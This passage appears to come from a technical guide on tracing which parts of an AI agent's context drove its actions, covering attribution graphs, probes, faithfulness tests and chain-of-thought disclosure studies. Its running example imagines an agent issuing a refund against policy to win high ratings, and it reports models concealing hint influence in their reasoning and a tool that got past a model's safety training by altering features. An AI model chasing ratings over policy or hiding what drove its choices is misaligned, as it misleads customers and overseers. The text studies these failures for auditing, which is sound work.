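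Error terms have no incoming links, so researchers can't trace influence back past them. In a representative graph for the 18-layer model, features and input tokens supplied 80 per cent of the input to the important nodes, but the researchers could trace only 61 per cent of the influence on the output all the way back to the prompt. In a harder case, a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

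Treating attention as fixed leaves a different gap in the graph's explanation. Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended by choosing option B, 1945. The graph linked the answer to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model identified B as the correct option, because that happened when the model computed where to attend. An agent's tool calls contain a lot of text copied from earlier in the context, so they raise the same problem. A graph for the order number in the refund call C8 would probably link it to the same number in the lookup result C5, without explaining why the model picked that order.

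The graphs also leave out inactive features. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku has features for being unable to answer. These are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain a made-up answer, an investigator has to find out why those features were inactive. In the refund run, the important event might likewise be that something suppressed a feature for "the policy forbids this". The standard graph would not show that feature. Ameisen and colleagues recommend comparing pairs of prompts, such as one with a familiar name and one with an invented name, and examining the features active in at least one of the two.

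Tests of whole graphs gave mixed results. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. When the researchers changed features, the effects in the transcoder version and the original model were fairly similar one layer later but diverged more and more after that. A path through many layers therefore deserves less trust than a short one. Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on the method for safety audits, because even when an audit finds nothing wrong, there is a significant chance that the method missed a problem.

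### From one token to an agent's run

Each graph explains one token. With the lengths assumed earlier, the four texts the model wrote in the refund run total 120 tokens and would need 120 graphs. A real agent may write thousands of tokens in a single step. Longer contexts also make each graph larger. Haiku's transcoder had an average of 235 active features per token, so an input of 12,400 tokens, the average in the GAIA2 failures described earlier, would have about 2.9 million active features. A person can label and group only a few dozen by hand.

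Comparing two steps is also difficult because the same idea may activate different features each time. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. If a feature for late deliveries appeared in the graph for C4 but not for C7, the model might have stopped using the delay, or it might have represented it with a neighbouring feature. It is therefore safer to compare groups of related features than single ones.

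Two studies have nevertheless applied attribution graphs to longer texts. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examines why a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model so often writes "Wait". The study's transcoder was trained to capture only how reasoning training had changed the MLPs, which takes far fewer active features than describing the whole model. In one case, the model had reasoned for about 1,100 tokens and correctly concluded that the answer to a competition problem was 70, but its most likely next word was "Wait".

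The prediction came mainly from features that promote hesitation words, which received input from features active on formatting markers in the prompt. The graph showed no meaningful contribution from the "70" and no features for checking or uncertainty, so it doesn't support the natural reading that the model doubted the answer.

The model may still have checked something. The graph has features only for what the extra training changed, so a check carried out by the older parts of the network would not appear as a feature, and changes to attention remain unexplained. Hu and colleagues' follow-up test is more convincing. They removed the 5,623 features of these two kinds, 2.4 per cent of the total, and let the altered model write complete solutions. Average length fell from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and dropped from 26 to 20 per cent on the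 other. An investigator could run a similar test on an agent by suppressing a group of features at one token and seeing how the rest of the run changes.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) built a graph for every step of written reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B. It reduced each graph to summary figures, such as the number of active features and how densely they were linked, without trying to match features across steps. It then trained a classifier to predict from these figures whether the step was wrong. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a method ranks a random wrong step above a random correct one (0.5 is guessing). The last column shows how many correct steps the classifier also flags when set to catch 95 per cent of the errors.

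| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method | Correct steps flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 0.759 | 0.588 | 79 |
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.765 | 37 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.702 | 0.626 | 80 |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors, but false alarms on this scale would make the classifier useless for monitoring an agent. It also transfers poorly to tasks outside its training data. After training on arithmetic alone, it scored only 0.570 on the word problems, compared with 0.706 for a classifier trained on all three tasks. Zhao and colleagues consider the method too computationally intensive for routine use.

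The method is more useful for examining single cases. In the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model had correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied the result by 7 too early. The attribution graph showed an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When that feature was set to zero, the model added 7 before multiplying and reached the correct answer, 147.

### Reading the model's state before a tool call

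A much cheaper way to look inside is a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies internal values by learned weights and adds them up. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, used probes to read the state of two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, just before each action. They averaged the state over the last 32 tokens and converted it into sparse features *z* with a sparse autoencoder, a relative of the transcoder that reconstructs the state itself. The estimated probability that the step requires a tool is

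*p* = σ(*w* · *z* + *b*)

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *w* and *b* are learned. In one conversation about company finances, the probability was 0.88 when the user asked for Tesla's income statement and 0.20 at a follow-up that needed no new data.

The probe was right on 75.3 per cent of the steps it had not seen for GPT-OSS and 71.4 per cent for Gemma, where guessing would give about half. A companion probe for the riskiness of the next call was right 90.3 per cent of the time for GPT-OSS. This is only slightly better than always answering "low", which would have been right 88.8 per cent of the time because 876 of the 987 calls were low-risk. The probe did recognise 49 of the 69 high-risk calls.

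The labels record what the task required, which isn't always what the agent did. When Tatsat and Shater replayed 760 conversations, GPT-OSS skipped the tool in 34 per cent of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these omissions. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) also reports a readable signal that a tool is needed even when the agent fails to call it. So a high reading before C4 would suggest that the model had registered the need for a lookup, but it would not show that this was why the agent made the call.

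Sparse features were meant to make such readings easier to explain, but the strongest ones for tool need had labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", which may reflect the topics in the training data. Probes on the raw state were also more accurate than probes on these features on the held-out steps. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) found the opposite on another benchmark, where a probe with 151 inputs reached an AUROC of 0.934 and one with 94,720 reached 0.880. The larger probe had only 900 training prompts and fitted them almost perfectly, so it had probably learned details that did not carry over to new prompts.

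Tatsat and Shater also set the ten most important features to zero for GPT-OSS, and the probe's prediction changed in four of ten cases. This shows which features the probe depends on. As they acknowledge, it doesn't show that the model uses those features to decide on a tool call. Showing that would require changing the features while the model writes.

Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, came closer to such a test. They ran Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent for a shop and trained a probe to detect whether the output of one call supplied an argument of a later one, as the lookup C4 supplies the order number for C8. The probe's AUROC was 0.869, compared with 0.792 for a baseline that used only the order of the calls. Much of the dependency structure can therefore be predicted from call order, but the model's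 state added some information.

They then used activation patching, which replaces internal values in one run with values recorded in another. Patching the state at the earlier call shifted the probe's reading at a later point towards the other run's pattern of dependencies, but the agent's tool call stayed the same. The information was present and passed on to later steps, but they found no sign that it controlled the choice of tool. In the refund case, a probe could therefore find "high ratings" in the model's state at C7 even if the ratings had no effect on the decision.

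### Where to build the graphs

Because graphs are expensive and probes show only what is present, an investigator would do best to save the graphs for one or two tokens. For the refund run, the work could go like this:

1. Use resampling to find the step where the outcome was still open, here C7, and the sentence in it that changed the refund rate most.
2. Find the token where the choice becomes definite. If C7 reaches "I will" and the next word could be "refund" or "report", build the graph for "refund" at that position.
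3. Build another graph with the same settings at an earlier choice, such as the name of the lookup tool in C4.
4. Label and group the features in both graphs, and compare the groups.
5. Suppress any group that matters only in the later graph, and resample the rest of the run.

A token is most informative if the model could still have produced a different one. The tool name in C8 would be a poor choice for the later graph because the agent has already written in C7 that it will issue a refund, and the graph might show little more than copying from that statement.

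Suppose that, at C7, paths through features for high ratings carried 30 per cent of the influence on "refund" and error terms supplied 40 per cent, and that no ratings features appeared in the graph for C4. The ratings would be a plausible reason for the change, but the unexplained 40 per cent could include a stronger one. The ratings features would also probably be missing from C4's graph simply because the memory hadn't arrived yet. A third graph at the same token in C7, with C6 deleted from the context, would make a fairer comparison. If suppressing the ratings features then cut refunds from 58 per cent to 15 per cent, while suppressing the same number of random features changed little, the investigator would have good evidence that the ratings features mattered.

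This procedure combines steps from separate studies, none of which applied it to an agent's run. The resources it needs and its success rate are therefore unknown. Anthropic's success rate of one prompt in four came from much simpler texts.

### Software for building and reading graphs

Researchers outside Anthropic can build the graphs with circuit-tracer, an open-source library that Michael Hanna, Mateusz Piotrowski and two of the Anthropic authors released in 2025. Hu and colleagues used it for their seven-billion-parameter model, and Zhao and colleagues used it for Llama 3.1 8B. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the approach to Gemma-3-4b-it, which also reads images.

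The library needs access to the model's internal values and transcoders trained for that model, so an outside auditor can't use it on an agent whose developer keeps the weights private. A small proxy model can estimate which passages support an action, but a graph of the proxy would show the proxy's computation, not the agent's.

Most work on open models uses a separate transcoder for each layer, which takes less compute to train than a cross-layer transcoder but produces graphs that are harder to follow. In the representative example above, 37 per cent of the influence could be traced to the prompt with per-layer transcoders, compared with 61 per cent with a cross-layer one. Some papers use "attribution graph" for a different kind of graph. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026), each node is the state of a whole token at one layer, so the graph shows where information went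 but has no labelled features.

Reading one graph can take an expert hours. In *Circuit Oracle* (ICML 2026), Tan, Kabir and colleagues give this work to a team of AI agents. A user asks a question in plain language, such as whether a prediction depends on irrelevant features, and the agents follow links through the graph and can change features to test an idea. The researchers tested the system on finding irrelevant features, extracting knowledge a model had been trained to conceal, and getting past a model's safety training by altering its features. On each task, the system matched or beat methods that don't use the graph. Where it only matched them, the graph may have added little. Gaps in the graph also carry over into the agents' answers, and fluent wording could make them harder to notice.

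### Whether two analysts would find the same thing

A graph depends on many choices, including the transcoder, the pruning threshold and how features are grouped. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much such choices matter for a related method that looks for circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a task. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices, including how to remove a connection, how to measure the effect and how many connections to keep. Every option came from a published implementation.

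Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each one into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread. If *n*_c of the *N* circuits lead to statement *c*, the chance that two of them lead to different statements is

*F* = 1 − Σ_c *n*_c(*n*_c − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

The result was 73.2 per cent. The most common statement, supported by 41 per cent of the circuits, was that the behaviour occurred in the early layers. The next most common, supported by 28 per cent, was that it occurred in the late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4 per cent of their combined connections.

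Part of this instability comes from the size of the circuits. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from the statements, 27.1 per cent of pairs still disagreed. Using a single way to measure effects reduced disagreement more than fixing any other single choice, but the original figure was still 59.4 per cent. Circuits of equal size agreed more often than random ones did, which shows that the circuits weren't arbitrary.

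The study tested one small, old model on one task and did not use transcoders, so the 73.2 per cent figure can't be applied to Anthropic's graphs. Transcoder graphs could be more stable, because labelled groups of features are less sensitive to the loss of any one connection, or less stable, because people choose the groups. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which the circuit changes with the examples used to find it, and proposes a method that guarantees stability within set limits.

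*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports that such choices can also determine whether two versions of a model appear to share a circuit. Someone comparing C4 with C7 faces much the same risk, and should choose the transcoder, pruning threshold and grouping rules before building either graph. Repeating the comparison with other reasonable settings would then show whether the ratings features matter at C7 each time or only under one threshold.

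## Testing whether a map is faithful

A map is faithful if its scores match what affected the model's output. No record of a run contains the correct scores, so an investigator has to derive predictions from the map and check those. Deletion, retention and repetition test a single map. Randomising the model's weights and planting a known cause test the method that produced the map, so one result can apply to many maps.

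### Deleting the top-scored text

The quickest check is to delete the text with the highest score and measure how much less likely the target becomes. Deleting almost any passage changes the probability somewhat, so the investigator also deletes random passages of the same length for comparison.

The table shows this test for the refund run, using the component lengths assumed earlier and invented log-probabilities. With the full context, the log-probability of choosing the refund tool at C8 is −1.2. The control for each row is 20 random deletions from C1 to C5.

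| Text deleted | Tokens | Log-probability | Drop | Average random drop | Largest random drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C7, thought in favour of a refund | 80 | −5.4 | 4.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| C6, memory of well-rated refunds | 140 | −1.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| C6 and C7 | 220 | −10.9 | 9.7 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

A map that gives every part of the text nearly the same score passes the test if it ranks C7 first. If C7 mattered no more than random text, its drop would be the largest of the 21 only about 5 per cent of the time.

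A traced map that puts C6 first may be correct even though it seems to fail the deletion test. Deleting C6 has less effect than the average random deletion, but C7 repeats the memory's information about ratings, so the refund stays likely without C6. Deleting both components lowers the log-probability by 9.7, more than twice the sum of their separate drops. To test the traced map fairly, the investigator would have to delete C6 before the agent writes C7 and then resample the thought.

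The control also has a weakness, because nearly every random passage comes from the policy, which makes up 500 of the 560 tokens in C1 to C5. In a longer run, the investigator should draw some control passages from other thoughts and tool results, which resemble the deleted text more closely.

Traced maps sometimes score better than flat attribution in deletion tests. The text graphs in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* did so in all 40 comparisons across two datasets, by 11 per cent on average.

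Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that deletion tests also tend to favour methods that work by deletion. When they removed the top-ranked segment for Qwen3-8B, AttriBoT, which estimates leave-one-out scores, caused the largest drop on each of three datasets. ContextCite, which fits a formula to random deletions, was best at predicting the effects of random deletions. The advantage isn't guaranteed, since ContextCite did best on both tests for LLaMA3-8B. Even so, a good deletion result for a leave-one-out map is partly a check that the program works.

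### Keeping only the top-scored text

The opposite test removes everything except the top-scored text. Suppose the investigator keeps the tool descriptions and the user's question and adds only the memory C6. If the log-probability of the refund is then −6.2, compared with an average of −12.6 when random passages of the same length replace C6, the memory clearly supports the refund. Duplicated evidence doesn't interfere with this test, so C6 passes it after failing the deletion test.

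However, a passage that supports the action can pass this test without having influenced it, as a goodwill clause that the agent ignored might.

Trinh and colleagues combine the two tests and measure whether the model answers questions correctly:

sufficiency = (accuracy with top text only − accuracy without context) / (accuracy with full context − accuracy without context)

necessity = (accuracy with full context − accuracy without top text) / (accuracy with full context − accuracy without context)

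With Qwen3-32B, the two passages that AttriBoT ranked highest gave a sufficiency of 0.76 but a necessity of only 0.07. Each question came with six passages chosen for their relevance, so the other four could usually supply the missing facts.

The missing facts can also come from the model's training. Trinh and colleagues trained each model on the documents from which half of the passages came, then scored the passages again. Agreement between the old and new rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings, and the methods that use log-probabilities gave lower scores. They treat this as a fault in the methods. But if the model no longer needs a passage, a lower score is correct for an investigator who asks what affected the output. It doesn't mean that the passage fails to support the answer.

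### Comparing maps that keep different amounts of text

Comparisons between attribution methods can go wrong if the test leaves more text in place for one method than for another. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in a popular pair of tests. The retention test keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score (between 0 and 1) and replaces the embeddings of the other tokens with zeros. The deletion test removes each token with that probability instead.

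A method that assigns high scores throughout a text keeps more of it in the retention test. On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words and got a result of 0.132. Integrated Gradients, an established method that adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one, kept 18 words and got 0.089. Random scores beat every method except Huang and Chan's own, Grad-ELLM, which kept 62 words.

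Their correction raises every score *s*ᵢ to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a set value π:

(*s*₁^α + *s*₂^α + … + *s*ₘ^α) / *m* = π

Suppose four tokens have scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.09, so the program keeps 35 per cent of them on average. With α = 0.5, the scores become 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, which raises the average to 55 per cent without changing the order. Huang and Chan apply this to every method for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the results as the area under a curve.

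After the correction, no method dominated the retention test. The eight methods averaged between 0.46 and 0.51 for one model and between 0.42 and 0.47 for the other, compared with 0.43 and 0.37 for random scores. Most of the advantage over random scores appeared only when the program kept more than half of the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the model needs more context to do the task or because the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order.

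Grad-ELLM had the highest average on the corrected deletion test for both models, but the evidence that it is better is weak. It led by 0.520 to 0.517 on one model and by 0.919 to 0.887 on the other. The second lead depends on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that is one of the five datasets. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would fall to fourth place on that model. Huang and Chan also chose, for each dataset and model, the number of layers that gave Grad-ELLM the best score.

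### Damaged text as unusual input

Grad-ELLM scored 2.4 on BoolQ. A score above 1 means that deleting part of the text changed the model's output more than deleting all of it. Such a score probably reflects how the model reacts to damaged text more than which words it used.

If an investigator deletes the lookup result C5 but leaves the call C4, the refund might become less likely only because the conversation no longer makes sense. Language models learn from mostly intact text, so a gap like this can change their output. Random deletions cause similar damage, which is another reason to include them, but they can't correct for damage specific to one passage. Replacing C5 with another plausible result avoids leaving a gap, but the score then depends on which result is chosen.

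Another solution is to retrain the model so that the gaps are no longer unusual. According to Bau Lab, Hooker and colleagues did this in 2019 by removing from the training data the features that a method ranked highest, then training a new model on what remained. Many popular methods did no better than choosing features at random. Retraining a large language model for each map is impractical. A new model may also learn to rely on other evidence, so the test doesn't directly show what the original model used.

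### Repeating the map

If the top component changes when the investigator runs the method again, the ranking is not reliable enough to report. This matters for any method with a random element, such as ContextCite, and for the attention-based method in the long-context study described below, because Zhang and colleagues report that its results vary between runs.

Comparing methods is harder, because two methods can disagree without either being wrong, as temporal gain and leave-one-out do about C6 and C7. Agreement can also mislead, because gradients and leave-one-out can both miss the same duplicated evidence.

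The investigator can also paraphrase part of the context, keep the refund call fixed, and score it again. Suppose the user's question becomes "My parcel hasn't come, any news?" and the policy now ranks first. Either the map is unstable or the model responds differently to the new wording. Repeating the deletion test on both versions helps show which. If deleting the policy has the same effect in both, the change came from the scoring method. Claims about circuits inside a model can be similarly unstable, as Mahale's experiment with GPT-2 showed.

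### Randomising the model's weights

A map should change if someone replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied this test to image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), randomising the layers one by one, starting from the output. The maps from plain gradients changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, hardly did. The Guided Backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines in a picture without a trained model.

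Adebayo and colleagues found that their results for Integrated Gradients depended on how they compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible in absolute values after they had randomised many layers, but the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately when they used signed values. They concluded that judging maps by eye is unreliable.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes a test that uses models trained on shuffled labels until they have memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. If a method gives much the same map for such a model as for one trained on the correct labels, it can't explain how the second model connects images to those labels.

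Later papers found limits to what these tests can establish. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did, so its earlier failure depended partly on the task. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues proved that random noise scores very well on the original test's similarity measure, because two noise maps have nothing in common. They also found that Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients when they blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output.

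Binder and colleagues give another reason why a good map may change only a little when a layer is randomised. Some networks copy information past each layer, so much of the output can stay the same, and a faithful map should then stay similar too. The randomisation test can detect a method whose maps don't depend on the model, but it can't rank the methods that pass.

Text has received less attention. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomising the layers of BERT, an older language model, made its Integrated Gradients maps quite different, as it should.

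For agents, the test quickly identifies scores that don't depend on the acting model. For example, the text-similarity scorer from the Tokengeist tests would give the same map after randomisation. So would a proxy model, if someone randomised the acting model but kept the recorded text. Randomising the proxy would show only that the map depends on the proxy.

### Planting a known cause

The most direct test is to put a known cause into the context and check whether the map highlights it. Mahale and Shah tested their replay methods on artificial processes for the same reason. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this for long contexts by hiding a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in unrelated text and asking the model for the password. The names are invented, so the model can't know the answer from its training.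 After checking that the model answered correctly, they scored every token of the prompt.

Their Hit Ratio is the share of the total score that goes to the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question. The table gives it as a percentage for Mistral-7B, averaged over different positions of the hidden sentence. AT2 is the method from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. ABO, which Zhang and colleagues developed, adjusts the attention to each token to make the answer as likely as possible and uses the adjustments as scores.

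| Length of the context in tokens | Same score for every token | Gradient size | AT2 | ABO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 10.2 | 20.4 | 45.3 |
| 3,000 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 14.4 | 27.8 |
| 5,000 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 18.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 15.4 |

At 10,000 tokens, all six existing methods gave more than 90 per cent of the score to irrelevant text, often to punctuation and common words such as "the". Zhang and colleagues call this a collapse, but the measure exaggerates it because relevant tokens make up a smaller part of a longer text, so many tiny scores elsewhere can outweigh them. AT2 improved with length when the average scores of relevant and irrelevant tokens were compared. The average relevant token scored about 3 times as high as the average irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens, and about 8 times as high at 10,000.

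The low Hit Ratio is still a problem for anyone who adds up token scores by component, because a 5,000-token web page could outrank the one-line instruction that the agent followed. Gradient size was a poor guide by either comparison, since it gave relevant tokens less than twice the score of the others at every length.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a retention test on long question-answering prompts. When they removed the lower-scoring half of the tokens, Qwen3-14B answered about 80 per cent of the questions correctly with every method. When they removed 95 per cent, accuracy was 51 per cent with ABO, 36 per cent with AT2 and about 10 per cent with gradients. A retention test that keeps half of the text may therefore miss large differences between maps.

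Finding a password resembles tracing the order number in C8 to the lookup result C5. It is weaker evidence that a map can find a motive like the one in C6, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers only this kind of retrieval. To test for motives, an investigator could give the agent a memory that customers rate conversations highly when the agent mentions the weather. If the agent mentions the weather in 60 per cent of runs with this memory and 2 per cent without it, the memory caused most of the mentions in the runs that included it. The investigator can then count how often the map ranks the memory first in those runs. Planted causes may still be easier to find than natural ones, as the inserted errors in failure benchmarks were.

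### The dispute over attention

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Jain and Wallace found that these weights often didn't correlate with gradient scores, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes how Serrano and Smith set the highest attention weight to zero and found that the prediction often stayed the same.

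Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation. They trained models to make the same predictions with different attention weights, then gave those weights to a simpler network. The network did poorly with them, but weights from normal training helped it, so the original weights had captured something useful. On some datasets, though, a model with equal weights for every word did about as well as the original model, which suggests that the original hardly needed attention on those datasets.

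*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that the debate proved neither side right. Most of it concerned small text classifiers with a single attention mechanism, so the results don't carry over directly to language models with hundreds of attention heads. Huang and Chan's experiments show that how well attention compares with other methods can depend on the test. With Mistral, deleting the tokens that received the most attention in the last layer changed more of the model's answers than deleting the tokens chosen by any other method. In a different test that kept the attention weights fixed while deleting tokens, several methods consistently did better than attention.

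### Testing the story that a map suggests

A faithful map can still lead to a false explanation. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey et al., 2019) used interventions to test claims based on saliency maps of game-playing agents. It argues that such maps should be used to explore an agent's behaviour, not to explain it.

In the refund run, someone might similarly claim that the agent issued the refund because it wanted high ratings. An investigator can test this by changing the memory to say that past refunds earned low ratings, then resampling C7. If the refund rate stays at 58 per cent, the ratings were probably not the reason. C6 might still have mattered, as the map indicated, for instance because any memory about refunds made the model more likely to issue one.

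### Plausible maps that may be wrong

Agreement with human annotators is a common way to evaluate maps, but it doesn't test faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Annotators, like the readers in the study by Qian and colleagues, can judge only whether a passage looks like a good reason.

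In an example from Huang and Chan, a model classified a film review as negative. Grad-ELLM highlighted the phrase "very little positive", while other methods picked out isolated words such as "positive". The full phrase is a more plausible reason for the classification, but the model may have relied on other negative words in the review. Only a test on the model could show whether the phrase affected the result.

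Optimising a method for human agreement could make its maps more misleading. Most people would accept a two-day delay as the reason for a refund, so a map that put C5 first would satisfy them and draw attention away from the memory. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* warns that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when it has legal consequences. Low agreement doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful, since a model can act on details that no person would consider relevant.

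### Checks to report beside a map

Bau Lab's checklist for attribution projects recommends reporting how far several methods agree, running the randomisation tests and justifying the baseline. It also includes a comparison with human intuition, which is useful for spotting surprises but should not count as validation. For a map of an agent's step, a reader needs at least the following:

1. **The setup:** the exact target, any contrast, the units, the scoring method, and whether the acting model or a proxy produced the scores.
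2. **Deletion:** the drop after deleting the top-scored text, beside the results of at least 20 random deletions of equal length.
3. **Duplicates:** the drop after deleting the top-scored text together with any passage that repeats it.
4. **Retention:** the probability of the target when only the top-scored text remains, the share of tokens kept, and the result for random text of the same length.
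5. **Stability:** how often the top component stayed first across repeated runs, a second type of method and a paraphrase.
6. **Randomisation:** whether the method's maps change when the scoring model has random weights.
7. **Planted causes:** how often the method ranked a known cause first in runs of similar length, with the same type of cause that the map claims to have found.

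## What a map cannot show about the model's reasoning

In the refund run, the traced map gave the user's question 71 per cent of the credit for the order lookup, C4, and gave the memory of well-rated refunds, C6, 70 per cent of the credit for the thought C7. These figures suggest, but do not establish, that the agent stopped acting for the customer and started acting for a high rating. For that to be true, the memory must have influenced C7, and must have done so because of the ratings. For the same concern to extend to future customers, the agent must also have begun to seek high ratings in general.

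### From scores to influence

Deleting C6 and resampling C7 would show whether the memory affected the outcome, but not whether the agent had changed how it decides. To test that, an investigator could put the memory into the context before C3 and rerun the agent from there. If the agent immediately argues for a refund, it would have acted on the memory from the start, and the shift in the map only reflects when the memory entered the context. If it still looks up the order first and uses the memory only after learning of the delay, the delay probably made the memory relevant.

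The shift could also come from a proxy model that processes the run differently from the agent, or from the cut-off used to draw the map. Resampling rules out both explanations because it relies on the agent's own behavior.

### From influence to a reason

Even if the memory made the refund more likely, the ratings may not have been the reason. The record of past refunds could suggest that the company permits them, or the word "refund" could make the model more likely to write it again. The table adds two edits to the low-ratings test described earlier and shows what each explanation predicts for the refund rate.

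| New wording of the memory | Ratings are the reason | Past refunds suggest permission | The word "refund" is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past refunds earned low ratings | Falls | Stays | Stays |
| Past refunds earned high ratings, but customers can no longer give ratings | Falls | Stays | Stays |
| Past refunds earned high ratings, but the company later ruled that they broke policy | Stays | Falls | Stays |

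The second row guards against a weakness of the first, since low ratings might make the agent avoid refunds by suggesting that refunds cause problems. If the rate falls in all three rows, more than one explanation may be partly right.

A result that matches the first column would show that the decision depended on the information about ratings, and in that limited sense the ratings were a reason for the refund. The result wouldn't show that the model weighed the ratings against the policy, or that anything in the model resembles a wish to be liked.

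### From one decision to a lasting goal

An agent that once used ratings as a reason may have done so only because of the material it was given. In the experiment behind the refund example, Shao, Ren and colleagues saw no unsafe behaviour from models without memory. This suggests that the tendency depended on the stored records and that deleting them might remove it.

An agent with a lasting goal of getting high ratings would pursue them by various means, such as vouchers, flattery or a direct request for five stars, even in conversations that had nothing to do with late parcels. It would put ratings ahead of other aims, for example by bending a policy it normally follows. If the goal had become part of the model through training, the behaviour would also continue after someone emptied the memory store. An agent with only a rule of thumb about refunds would issue more refunds and otherwise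 behave as before. Telling the two apart takes many runs in varied situations, and a map describes only one run.

### Whether models disclose what influenced them

C7 might mention only the long wait even if the ratings decided the matter, so reading it is not a reliable shortcut to the agent's reason. Haiku similarly described the school method of addition when its computation had worked differently. Many researchers still treat written reasoning, or chain of thought, as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also regarded it as a way to make models interpretable.

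Researchers test for such omissions by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint:

disclosure rate = switches that acknowledge the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

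Early results varied widely. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of such cues 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that it found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so a long and detailed C7 would be no more trustworthy than a short one.

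Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, the newest from early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and disclosed the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The disclosure rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it.

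These figures come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched for telltale phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models. The table compares the disclosure rates from the two methods for the five kinds of hint that used text.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Phrase search and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
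| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4 | 88.4 |

For the professor's opinion, the choice of judge changes the result by 43 points. The phrase search counts any reference to what the professor believes, even if the model presents its answer as independent work. The same ambiguity would affect an audit of C7, because the model can mention in a thought that refunds earned high ratings without giving this as the reason for the refund.

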